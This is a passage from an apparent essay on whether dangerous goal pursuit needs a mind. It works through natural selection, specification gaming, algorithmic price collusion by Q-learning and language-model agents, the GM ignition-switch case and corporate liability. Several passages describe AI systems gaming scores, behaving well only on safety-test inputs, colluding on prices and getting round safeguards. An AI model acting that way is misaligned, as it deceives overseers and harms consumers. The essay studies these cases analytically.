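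Gardner (2019), in a response to Okasha, adds that people are very good at solving problems about agents with goals. A logical puzzle that most people fail can become easy when someone restates it in those terms, and biologists who think of organisms as agents are more likely to notice interesting patterns. This is a reason to use the language of agency as a tool, much as a chess player does when asking what Stockfish wants.

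### No foresight and no target

Someone who thinks dangerous pursuit requires a mind could object that selection is an odd example because it has no foresight. The bacteria on the plate showed this when they failed to cross straight into a very high dose. A planner might have accepted slower growth for a few generations to reach a mutation that helped later, whereas selection favours whatever reproduces best now. This limits what selection can do, and doctors can exploit the limit when they combine drugs, but it did not prevent the deaths that Naghavi and colleagues counted.

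It is harder to say what selection aims at. Resistance can't be the target, because a population may lose it once the drug is gone. Survival is a better candidate, but selection doesn't reliably protect a population. A strain that multiplies faster inside a patient may displace its rivals, kill the patient before it can spread, and die out as a result. In general, we can say only that selection increases the share of whatever reproduces faster under present conditions. While people keep using antibiotics, this regularly leads towards bacteria that antibiotics don't kill.

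Selection is slow in elephants, but it can be fast in bacteria because they reproduce quickly. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, which would give 720 generations in 10 days. People would need about 18,000 years for as many, at 25 years a generation. The bacteria on the plate went through fewer generations because they were often held up at the edge of a band, but they still finished within two weeks. A company usually takes more than ten years to develop a new antibiotic.

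Another objection is that bacteria kill people, while selection is only a name for the pattern of which bacteria survive. Selection does not kill anyone without an infection. But the estimate of 1.14 million deaths comes from comparing resistant infections with the same infections caused by bacteria that the drugs can kill. Both involve bacteria, so the extra deaths are due to resistance, which selection made common. Blaming the bacteria also wouldn't support the premise that a mind must intend the harm, since hardly anyone thinks that bacteria intend anything.

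### How far selection passes

Natural selection meets two of the requirements for a counterexample. First, nothing in the process intends harm. Doctors and farmers affect which bacteria survive, but they are trying to treat infections. Second, the deaths don't depend on chance the way the hiker's death from a falling rock does. If a hospital changes its antibiotic, selection starts to favour bacteria that resist the new one, so patients may remain in danger after the change.

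Natural selection only partly satisfies the requirement of persistence and plasticity. Bacteria on the plate resumed their advance after each band stopped them, and they reached the highest dose through different mutations. But they failed when the dose increased too much from one band to the next, and it isn't clear that they had a single outcome to return to. Selection also lacks the internal mechanism that Nagel required. The torpedo measures its error and turns its rudder, whereas no part of a bacterial population measures how far it is from resistance. The population becomes resistant because some bacteria die and others divide.

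Selection is therefore a weaker example of goal-directed behaviour than the torpedo, though it kills many more people. A definition of pursuing a goal strict enough to exclude selection would not separate dangerous systems from safe ones, because selection can still make one drug after another ineffective.

### Training and selection

The writer Robert Wright compared the training of neural networks with natural selection, telling the political scientist Yascha Mounk that both work by trial and error. Evolution tends to preserve a connection between neurons if it helps an animal reproduce, and training strengthens a connection in an artificial network if it helps the network predict the next word. Nobody has to understand the resulting structure in either case.

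Wright also pointed out that mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas a technique called backpropagation works out which changes to a network are likely to help. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 5)². If w is now 3, the error is 4. A process like selection might make copies with weights of 2.7 and 3.3 and keep the second, which has the smaller error. Training instead calculates the slope of the error, which is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The minus sign means that raising w will reduce the error. If the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, without trying out any copies. This avoids an enormous amount of guesswork when a network has billions of weights.

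Training also has a target, because people choose the score. This makes it more like breeding racehorses than like evolution in the wild. Lehman and colleagues make the same distinction between experiments in which the researcher writes a measure of fitness and those in which organisms simply compete. Training usually adjusts one network repeatedly, whereas selection requires a population in which some members leave more descendants than others.

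These differences make training faster and better directed, but it still favors whatever scores well, even when the result isn't good. In one experiment collected by Lehman and colleagues, a system for repairing faulty programs had to fix one that sorted numbers. The test awarded points if the output was in order, and the system evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. The *CoastRunners* boat, trained by reinforcement learning, also scored well without doing the intended task.

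More worryingly, Ofria's organisms suggest that if a company repeatedly trains a model until it passes a safety test, the model may behave well only on inputs like those in the test. It would get the same score as a model that behaves well everywhere. Researchers would have to study real models to find out whether this happens, but watching what models do outside the test, as Ofria eventually did with his organisms, would be a sensible precaution.

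The comparison does not show that trained networks have no minds. Natural selection has no intentions, yet it produced people, who do. So the fact that a language model was trained by a mechanical process is not enough to show that it has no intentions.

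## Markets and pricing algorithms

Like natural selection, a market can produce a result that no trader intends. Economists usually explain this by assuming that each trader tries to make money. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how much depends on that assumption by replacing human traders with programs that made offers at random.

### Traders that bid at random

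Each buyer in the experiment bid a random price between zero and the most it could pay. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and an upper limit. When a bid reached the lowest ask, that buyer and the seller traded. The programs didn't learn from earlier rounds or try to get a good price.

Suppose three buyers in such a market value a book at £10, £7 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £3, £5 and £8. The largest possible total gain is £9 (10 + 7 − 3 − 5), which occurs when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If the £4 buyer gets the £3 seller's book instead, that trade gains only £1 and some of the £9 is lost. This seldom happens, because the £4 buyer never bids above £4, while the others often do.

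Gode and Sunder found that a ban on trading at a loss was enough to bring gains from trade close to the maximum. LiCalzi (2011) describes this as similar to what human traders achieve. Other economists deny that prices in these simulations settle near the level that theory predicts, and they point out that the ban restricts the traders and isn't part of the auction.

So a market can be orderly even if none of its traders has a purpose. This is little evidence about harm, because the result was good for the traders. The programs also didn't steer towards that result, since they would have kept bidding at random whatever happened. A better test of whether missing intentions are a reason to dismiss AI risk requires programs that respond to what their rivals do.

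### How a pricing program learns

By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues cite that figure in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to test whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

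A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, which here means the prices that the firms charged in the last period. Each column stands for a price it could charge now, and each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information.
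3. It records its profit and finds the row for the new prices.
4. It adjusts the estimate in the cell it has just used.

With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the adjustment is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

The 0.15 sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the 0.95 sets how much the next period counts compared with this one. Suppose the estimate for cutting the price is 640. The program tries a cut and makes a profit of 35.5, but the cut leads to a row whose best estimate is 610. The new estimate is 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (35.5 + 579.5), or about 636. The estimate for cutting has fallen, even if 35.5 was more than the program usually makes in a period. The table contains nothing about customers, agreements or what the rival is thinking.

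### Two sellers with high prices

In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm had maximized its profit in a single period, given the other's price, both would have charged about 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, which gave a table of 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

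At first the programs chose at random, and they experimented less and less as time went on. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and stopped a session when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist. The programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. In the setting studied most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It fell to 0.16 when the weight the programs gave to future profits was 0.35 instead of 0.95, as we would expect if they kept prices high because a price cut would reduce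 later profits.

### A price cut and what follows it

To find out what does happen, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs follow their tables again. We can work through a case in which both had been charging 1.78. In the version of the paper from 2019, Calvano and colleagues give the share of customers who buy from firm 1 as

share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

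where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 allows for people who buy from neither firm. When both prices are 1.78, firm 1 sells to about 41 of every 100 potential customers and makes 0.78 on each, for a profit of 32.3. The table shows what happens if it cuts to 1.62. The prices in period 2 follow the averages that Calvano and colleagues report. Those in periods 3 to 7 are invented, to fit their finding that the return usually takes five to seven periods.

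| Period | Price of the firm that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 29.2 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.4 |
| 7 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 31.4 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |

The cut earns the firm about 3 extra in period 1 and costs it about 23 over the next six periods. With later profits discounted by a factor of 0.95 per period, the firm ends up about 2.7 per cent worse off. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 3 to 4 per cent for cuts from this price, and cuts of the most tempting size were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

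Economists call the rival's drop to 1.54 a punishment, but the drop doesn't require resentment. The rival's table has a row for the prices 1.62 and 1.78, and the highest estimate in that row is for a low price.

The two programs' behaviour looks goal-directed. In 92 per cent of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points. But their coordination depended on the particular pairing. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The programs needed time to raise it again, though less than a tenth as long as the first time.

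### Punishment or poor learning

Prices might stay high because the programs have learned that undercutting is unprofitable, or because they have failed to discover profitable price cuts. Calvano and colleagues thought this difference mattered, since a firm would soon get rid of a program that missed easy profits.

Some recent work favours the second explanation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which firms using Q-learning can get locked into high prices once they stop experimenting, without having learned the value of undercutting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview, cites work in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough show no collusion. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

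Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment and saw prices return in the same way after a forced cut. They then switched learning off and tested the finished programs. They conclude that high prices survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that in about half the sessions each program played a best reply to the other, and that on average the programs lost only 0.2 per cent by not doing so. The two teams agree that the prices are high but still disagree about why the programs keep them high.

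Whether the programs are punishing price cuts matters for deciding whether this is harmful pursuit. If they have just stopped learning too early, their return to high prices may be no more purposeful than a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. Calvano and colleagues replied that after a small cut, both programs lower their prices further before raising them, whereas prices that were merely returning to their old level would start to rise at once. This is some evidence of punishment, though it isn't conclusive if the tables contain many odd responses to situations that the programs rarely met. Customers would see prices go back up whether or not the programs were punishing each other.

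Firms can also end up with high prices without punishing rivals for price cuts. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each firm uses an incorrect model of demand to estimate how its sales depend on its price. Suppose two neighboring cafés ignore each other's prices, and both happen to raise the price of coffee in the same month. Few customers leave, so each café concludes that its customers hardly care about price and raises it again. In the paper's analysis, firms' prices can come to move together in this way even if the firms experiment independently.

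### Petrol stations in Germany

These customers were all simulated, but real drivers in Germany may have paid more because of pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. There was no list of the stations that had bought it, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two of four ways within four weeks. For example, a station might start changing prices more often each day and responding faster to rivals. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around the middle of 2017.

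Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, which could distort a simple comparison. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, on the theory that head offices help to pay for new technology. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarise the results in a separate article (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. In places with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with places where none did.

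A margin is only part of the price. If a station buys petrol at €1.60 a litre and sells it at €1.70, a 40 per cent rise in its 10-cent margin adds 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The extra cost is small for each driver but large across a country.

Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations with no local competitors, or in small markets where only some stations adopted the software. Better demand forecasting could also raise margins, but it should do so at stations without competitors too, so the software seems to have weakened competition. Where every station had adopted it, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishments in the simulations.

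The researchers couldn't look inside the software, so they can't tell whether it learned this response or somebody programmed it in. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems, and stations that share a product may coordinate because of its design. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands they mention.

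### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which makes it impractical for most shops. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4, which needed no further training, in the same kind of market. In each of 300 periods, each model read the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period, then wrote new notes and set a price. Its main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit, and it could communicate with the other model only through prices.

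Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The first version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could easily write the first version without thinking about competition.

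The models sometimes wrote about the risk of a price war in their notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. Replacing the notes also erased whatever else the model had written there, which may itself have affected prices, but the opposite effects of the two sentences suggest that their content made a difference. We can predict that the model will charge more after writing that a price war should be avoided, without deciding whether it feared one.

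GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. They also cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

The newest experiments show that high prices depend heavily on how firms set the models up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when the models were alike. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one model was less patient than the other, and to 7 per cent when one had less data. Adding competitors also broke up the coordination, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't.

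Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. It is therefore unsafe to make a general assumption about whether language models will collude when firms use them.

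### The firms chose profit

A defender of the argument from missing intentions can say that people supplied the goal. Firms wanted profit, told their programs to pursue it, and got it. Samuel made the same point about checkers, and it is true, but wanting a profit is different from intending to overcharge. A baker, for example, usually makes money by selling bread that people want at a price they like.

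Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who has no wish to fix prices and asks ChatGPT whether letting it set her prices would lead her to collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it answered that it would not. If several merchants get the same answer and let it set their prices, their customers may still face prices close to a monopolist's, even though every merchant acted in good faith and nobody intended the harm. The high prices would also be more than an accident if the pricing programs respond to each price cut in a way that pushes prices back up.

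The evidence for this is strong in simulations, where we know what everyone intended but no real customer loses money. At the German petrol stations, real drivers paid more, but we don't know what the station owners and software designers intended, and some of them may have wanted less competition. Pricing programs are therefore a less certain counterexample than the torpedo that follows its own ship, though they are much closer to how companies use AI.

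### A law that looks for an agreement

American antitrust law is hard to apply to these programs because it also requires something like a shared intention. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so anyone who sues under it must show an agreement. Two station owners who meet and agree on a price break the law, but they generally don't if each merely watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut it, even if drivers pay the same.

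Calvano and colleagues think authorities have tolerated this second kind of coordination partly because the authorities believe it is extremely difficult for people. Programs may coordinate this way more easily, and they leave no record of a meeting. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions.

Plaintiffs have a better chance when competitors use the same software, because they can argue that its supplier organises the coordination. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords. In a similar suit, plaintiffs accused Las Vegas hotels of coordinating prices through the program Rainmaker. In August 2025 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the hotel case, holding that competing hotels do not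 restrain trade merely by each licensing the same software.

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software that autumn. California's main prohibition still requires that firms use the software as part of an agreement to restrain trade. New York barred landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners. Neither law clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn only from public prices.

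In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, told companies to understand their pricing technology and warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning doesn't remove the need to prove an agreement.

Some economists want authorities to examine the pricing rule itself. Investigators can put a program in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price, and watch how the program responds, whereas they can't rerun a manager's decisions. With language models, they would also have to test the whole set-up, because Bichler and colleagues found that whether the same sort of model behaves competitively can depend on what information it receives and how often it sets prices. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a forced price cut can't by itself show whether a program has learned to punish its rivals.

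## Corporations that do harm no member intended

Rival firms' pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. People inside a single company do reach agreements, by voting and signing orders, but the company can still do something most of them oppose.

### A committee that overrules its members

Suppose a three-person committee at a carmaker is considering a cheaper brake part. The committee's rule is to use the part if it is strong enough and the supplier is reliable.

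| Member | Is the part strong enough? | Is the supplier reliable? | Should we use the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers fit the rule, but the majority's answers don't. Most of the committee think the part is strong enough and most think the supplier is reliable, yet most are against using the part. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes only on whether to use the part, it rejects it. If it votes on strength and reliability and then applies its rule, it uses the part, although Ben and Cora both think this is a mistake.

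With a third condition, the committee can choose a part that all three members would have rejected. Suppose drivers must also be able to notice wear in time, and each member doubts a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee uses the part.

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting system can't fully solve this problem. No procedure can do all of the following:

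- accept any consistent set of opinions from each member
- give every member equal weight
- settle each question by the same method, looking only at the members' answers to that question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up at least one requirement. The committee gives up the third when it derives its answer to the last question from its answers to the others.

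### Whether a company can intend anything

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents, meaning that they represent how things are, have aims, and can act on both. A company can keep records of its sales, set a target and send staff to meet it. A crowd on a beach has no procedures for this, so it isn't an agent. They think that what a company believes and wants depends entirely on its members and on how its procedures combine their views, not on a separate mind. So predicting whether the carmaker will use the brake part requires knowing its rule as well as its members' opinions.

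The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the opposing view, that talk of what a group believes or wants is an indirect way of talking about its members. On his view, the committee intends nothing. Ana, Ben and Cora intend to vote honestly and abide by the rule, and a clerk intends to order the part. List and Pettit can object that this doesn't explain why the clerk orders a part that most of the committee opposed. Quinton's side can answer that the rule explains the order, and that the members all meant to follow the rule.

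On either view, the brakes can fail and people can die without anyone having intended it. Quinton would look for the intention in the members and find none. List and Pettit could say that the company intended to use the part, but that wouldn't mean it intended to hurt drivers.

List and Pettit's view is a problem for the argument that AI is harmless because it lacks intentions. If a company can have beliefs and aims because of how its procedures work, a machine might have them for the same reason. List compared group agents with AI systems in later work.

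### The General Motors ignition switch

For more than a decade, General Motors left a dangerous ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "Run" position. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

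GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). The team found that people in different parts of the company had different pieces of the explanation.

| Who | What they knew | Why the problem continued |
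|---|---|---|
| The engineer who approved the switch | It was far below GM's specification, and a changed switch replaced it in 2006 | He told nobody it was below specification and kept the old part number after the change |
| Engineers studying stalls, 2004–05 | The key could slip and cut the engine | They didn't realise that this also disabled the airbags |
| Staff studying airbag failures, from 2007 | Airbags had failed to inflate in Cobalt crashes | They didn't connect this with the known switch problem |
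| GM's outside lawyers, by 2011 | GM might have to pay punitive damages for its delay | They warned GM, but the investigation languished |
| Senior executives | Nothing about the switch for years, according to Valukas | Staff didn't bring the problem to them |

The engineer approved the switch in 2002. Fortune (2014) reports that his alternative was to change it and delay production. He signed an email to the supplier "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio", which suggests exasperation rather than malice.

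Drivers soon complained that their cars were stalling. GM's engineers reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that they saw the problem as "annoying but not particularly problematic". They classified it as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money.

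Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes how GM responded to the stalling in early 2005. In February GM sent its dealers a notice recommending that they advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. On 1 March, engineers presented a review committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM had staffed this committee with engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would notice when a problem in one system affected another, but nobody noticed the connection with the airbags.

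In 2006 the same engineer authorised a switch that was harder to turn but left the part number unchanged. Investigators later saw that accidents differed markedly before and after the 2008 model year, but they couldn't explain why, because they thought the switch was the same. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to begin the recall.

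Valukas also described habits that let people avoid responsibility. Members of Congress discussed two of them at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes his remark that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees". He had great difficulty finding out who had decided anything.

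### How many people died

GM originally counted 13 deaths (Fortune, 2015) and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. The fund GM set up to compensate victims accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, out of 4,343 claims in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The fund's deputy director said the rejected claimants couldn't show any connection to the switch. The figure of 124 is an estimate, because the fund's decision to pay a claim isn't a court finding about what caused the crash, but it is probably closer to the truth than GM's count.

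### What some staff knew from 2012

Valukas told Congress he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered relevant to safety. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed his account in a letter to him, calling his report in effect "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It accused him of leaving out material showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The group added in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that GM had already lost a court case on whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect.

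Federal prosecutors went further than Valukas. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that by the spring of 2012 some staff, including supervisors and lawyers, knew the switch could disable the airbags. GM had five days to notify the regulator of a safety defect but took about 20 months. Meanwhile, staff kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, and dealers went on selling used cars that had the switch, with certification that the ignition met all safety standards.

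The people who delayed the recall probably didn't want anyone to die. According to the prosecutors, they were waiting until GM could present and explain the problem properly. But they knew of fatal crashes in which the switch might have played a part, so ignorance can't fully explain the last two years of the delay.

### Pursuit of a goal or failure to coordinate

The case is an example of harmful pursuit only if GM kept steering towards something, as a torpedo turns whenever the ship it is following turns, and the deaths resulted from that steering. Until 2012 it looks more like a failure to coordinate. Valukas thought the engineers focused on cost because they didn't understand that the switch was a safety defect. If he is right, telling the 2005 committee that the switch disabled the airbags would probably have led them to fix it.

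GM did still steer somewhat towards low costs. The U.S. Attorney's Office adds that GM rejected an improvement to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs. GM later recalled about 2.6 million cars, so the better key would have cost at most around $2.6 million. GM's fund paid victims $594.5 million, and Bloomberg (2015) reported that the company paid another $900 million to settle the criminal investigation. A company steering competently towards profit would have bought the better key, but the engineers who knew the cost of the part in 2005 couldn't foresee the cost of the lawsuits.

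From 2012 the case looks more like the pursuit of a goal. People in the company who could act on the danger learned of it, and they worked around it while the sales continued. But because they knew, the case is less useful against the premise that a mind must intend the harm.

Other corporate scandals have the same difficulty. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. This was clearly goal-directed, but the engineers who wrote the software meant to deceive the testers. Somebody inside a company usually knows roughly what it is doing when it gets around obstacles skilfully, and if nobody knows, it is hard to show that the company was pursuing a goal. The GM case is therefore good evidence that an organisation can kill people without anyone intending to, but weaker evidence that it can do so by pursuing a goal.

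### How the law holds a company responsible

Courts often have to hold companies responsible without finding a mind that belongs to the company. One method, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes an employer liable for harm its employees do in the course of their work. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering bread, the cyclist can sue the bakery without showing that its owner did anything wrong.

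This is harder when a crime requires knowledge and no single employee knows enough. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer collected more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time, and the government prosecuted it for wilfully failing to file them.

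The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. For example, one teller might know that the customer had withdrawn $15,000 in a single visit, while a colleague knew that the bank had to report withdrawals of that size. Under the judge's instruction, the bank would then know that it had to report this withdrawal.

The appeals court rejected the bank's objection that the jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. Large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and the court thought they shouldn't be able to plead innocence on the grounds that no one person had combined that knowledge.

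Adding up what employees know doesn't show that the bank acted wilfully, and the judge treated wilfulness separately. The jury could find it if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge indifference, the jurors were to consider, among other things, whether the bank taught its staff the law and checked that they followed it. They could then assess the bank without looking for a state of mind that belonged to it.

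The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted two former head tellers of aiding the offence. The evidence was mixed on whether the bank had committed a crime that none of its members committed. One teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because the man making them was "a good customer". The jurors may have convicted the bank because of the head teller's knowledge or because of the bank's indifference, and we can't tell which from the verdict.

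If a court applied the same rule to GM, it might find that the company knew about the danger years before any one person did. By 2005 some engineers knew that the key slipped, and whoever designed the airbag system presumably knew that the airbags didn't work in the "Accessory" position. The prosecutors in 2015 didn't need this argument, because they had evidence about particular staff. They charged only the company, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the settlement.

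### Risky agents without intentions

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose similar methods for AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that present AI programs don't have intentions as people do, and warn that if the law requires intention for liability, a company might escape liability by giving a job to such a program.

They propose two remedies. First, where the law requires an intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, courts should judge the people behind the program by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, rather than by what they had in mind. Courts already do something similar in contract cases when they interpret someone's words as a reasonable person would understand them.

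Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several. An American public figure who sues a newspaper must show that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model knew its claims were false. Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing its training data and testing it, as a court might ask of the designers of a defective ladder.

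They also explain why liability sometimes depends on a person's state of mind. People might be afraid to speak about public affairs if they could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake, so the law protects them. A program has no such fear, so its makers can't claim this protection for its sake. Nor should a company owe less care because it has replaced a person with a program. A firm acting as a client's trusted financial adviser would owe the same high standard of care whether the advice came from software or a person.

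Ayres and Balkin agree with Saba that AI programs have no intentions, but they still want the law to control the risk. Their essay shows that the law can deal with a risk without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. It doesn't show that AI programs pursue goals, because courts can apply the same standards to a ladder that collapses, and a ladder has no goals.

Others want courts to look more closely at how a program behaves. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) uses experimental evidence that AI agents persist in goals and form strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. These factors would let a court distinguish a program that kept trying to get round a safeguard from one that failed once.

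### Corporations as slow AI

Several writers have described corporations as a kind of artificial intelligence that already exists. The computer designer Danny Hillis, in his essay *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019), treats corporations and nation states as machines built from people and technology. He thinks they develop their own goals, which may differ from those of the people who created them or work in them. Hillis builds on Wiener, who called large organisations machines of flesh and blood.

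The science-fiction writer Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a 2017 talk in Leipzig, calling corporations "slow AI". He likened them to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, with profit in place of paperclips. Stross thought that societies use regulators to control such machines, and that regulators often fail.

Ted Chiang, who also writes science fiction, drew a different lesson in an article for BuzzFeed News the same year. He noticed that the superintelligent machine people fear, which pursues one goal and ignores the damage, behaves much like an aggressive technology company. He suspected that technology executives imagine AI this way because their own companies work like this. Chiang took the comparison as a reason to worry about companies and to doubt the stories about machines.

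Chiang may be right about where the fear comes from, but a fear with an embarrassing origin can still be justified. He also thinks both the company and the imagined machine lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether one's goal still makes sense. He accepts that the people who run a company can do this, but thinks competition gives them little reason to.

### Members who can refuse

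Corporations consist of people, which seriously weakens the comparison, as Chiang's concession suggests. People write a company's plans and find ways round its obstacles, so a clever company shows only what minds can do together. It is therefore no evidence against step 2 of the argument from missing intentions, because a system with no mind in it might not steer equally well.

A company's members can also try to prevent harm. In 2005, a GM employee was driving an Impala at 45 miles an hour when it hit a pothole and stalled. She wrote to colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and added "I am thinking big recall". The House Energy and Commerce Committee heard that GM had recalled that model two days before the hearing, nearly nine years after her warning. Another employee told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he thought GM had forced his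 predecessor out for doing so.

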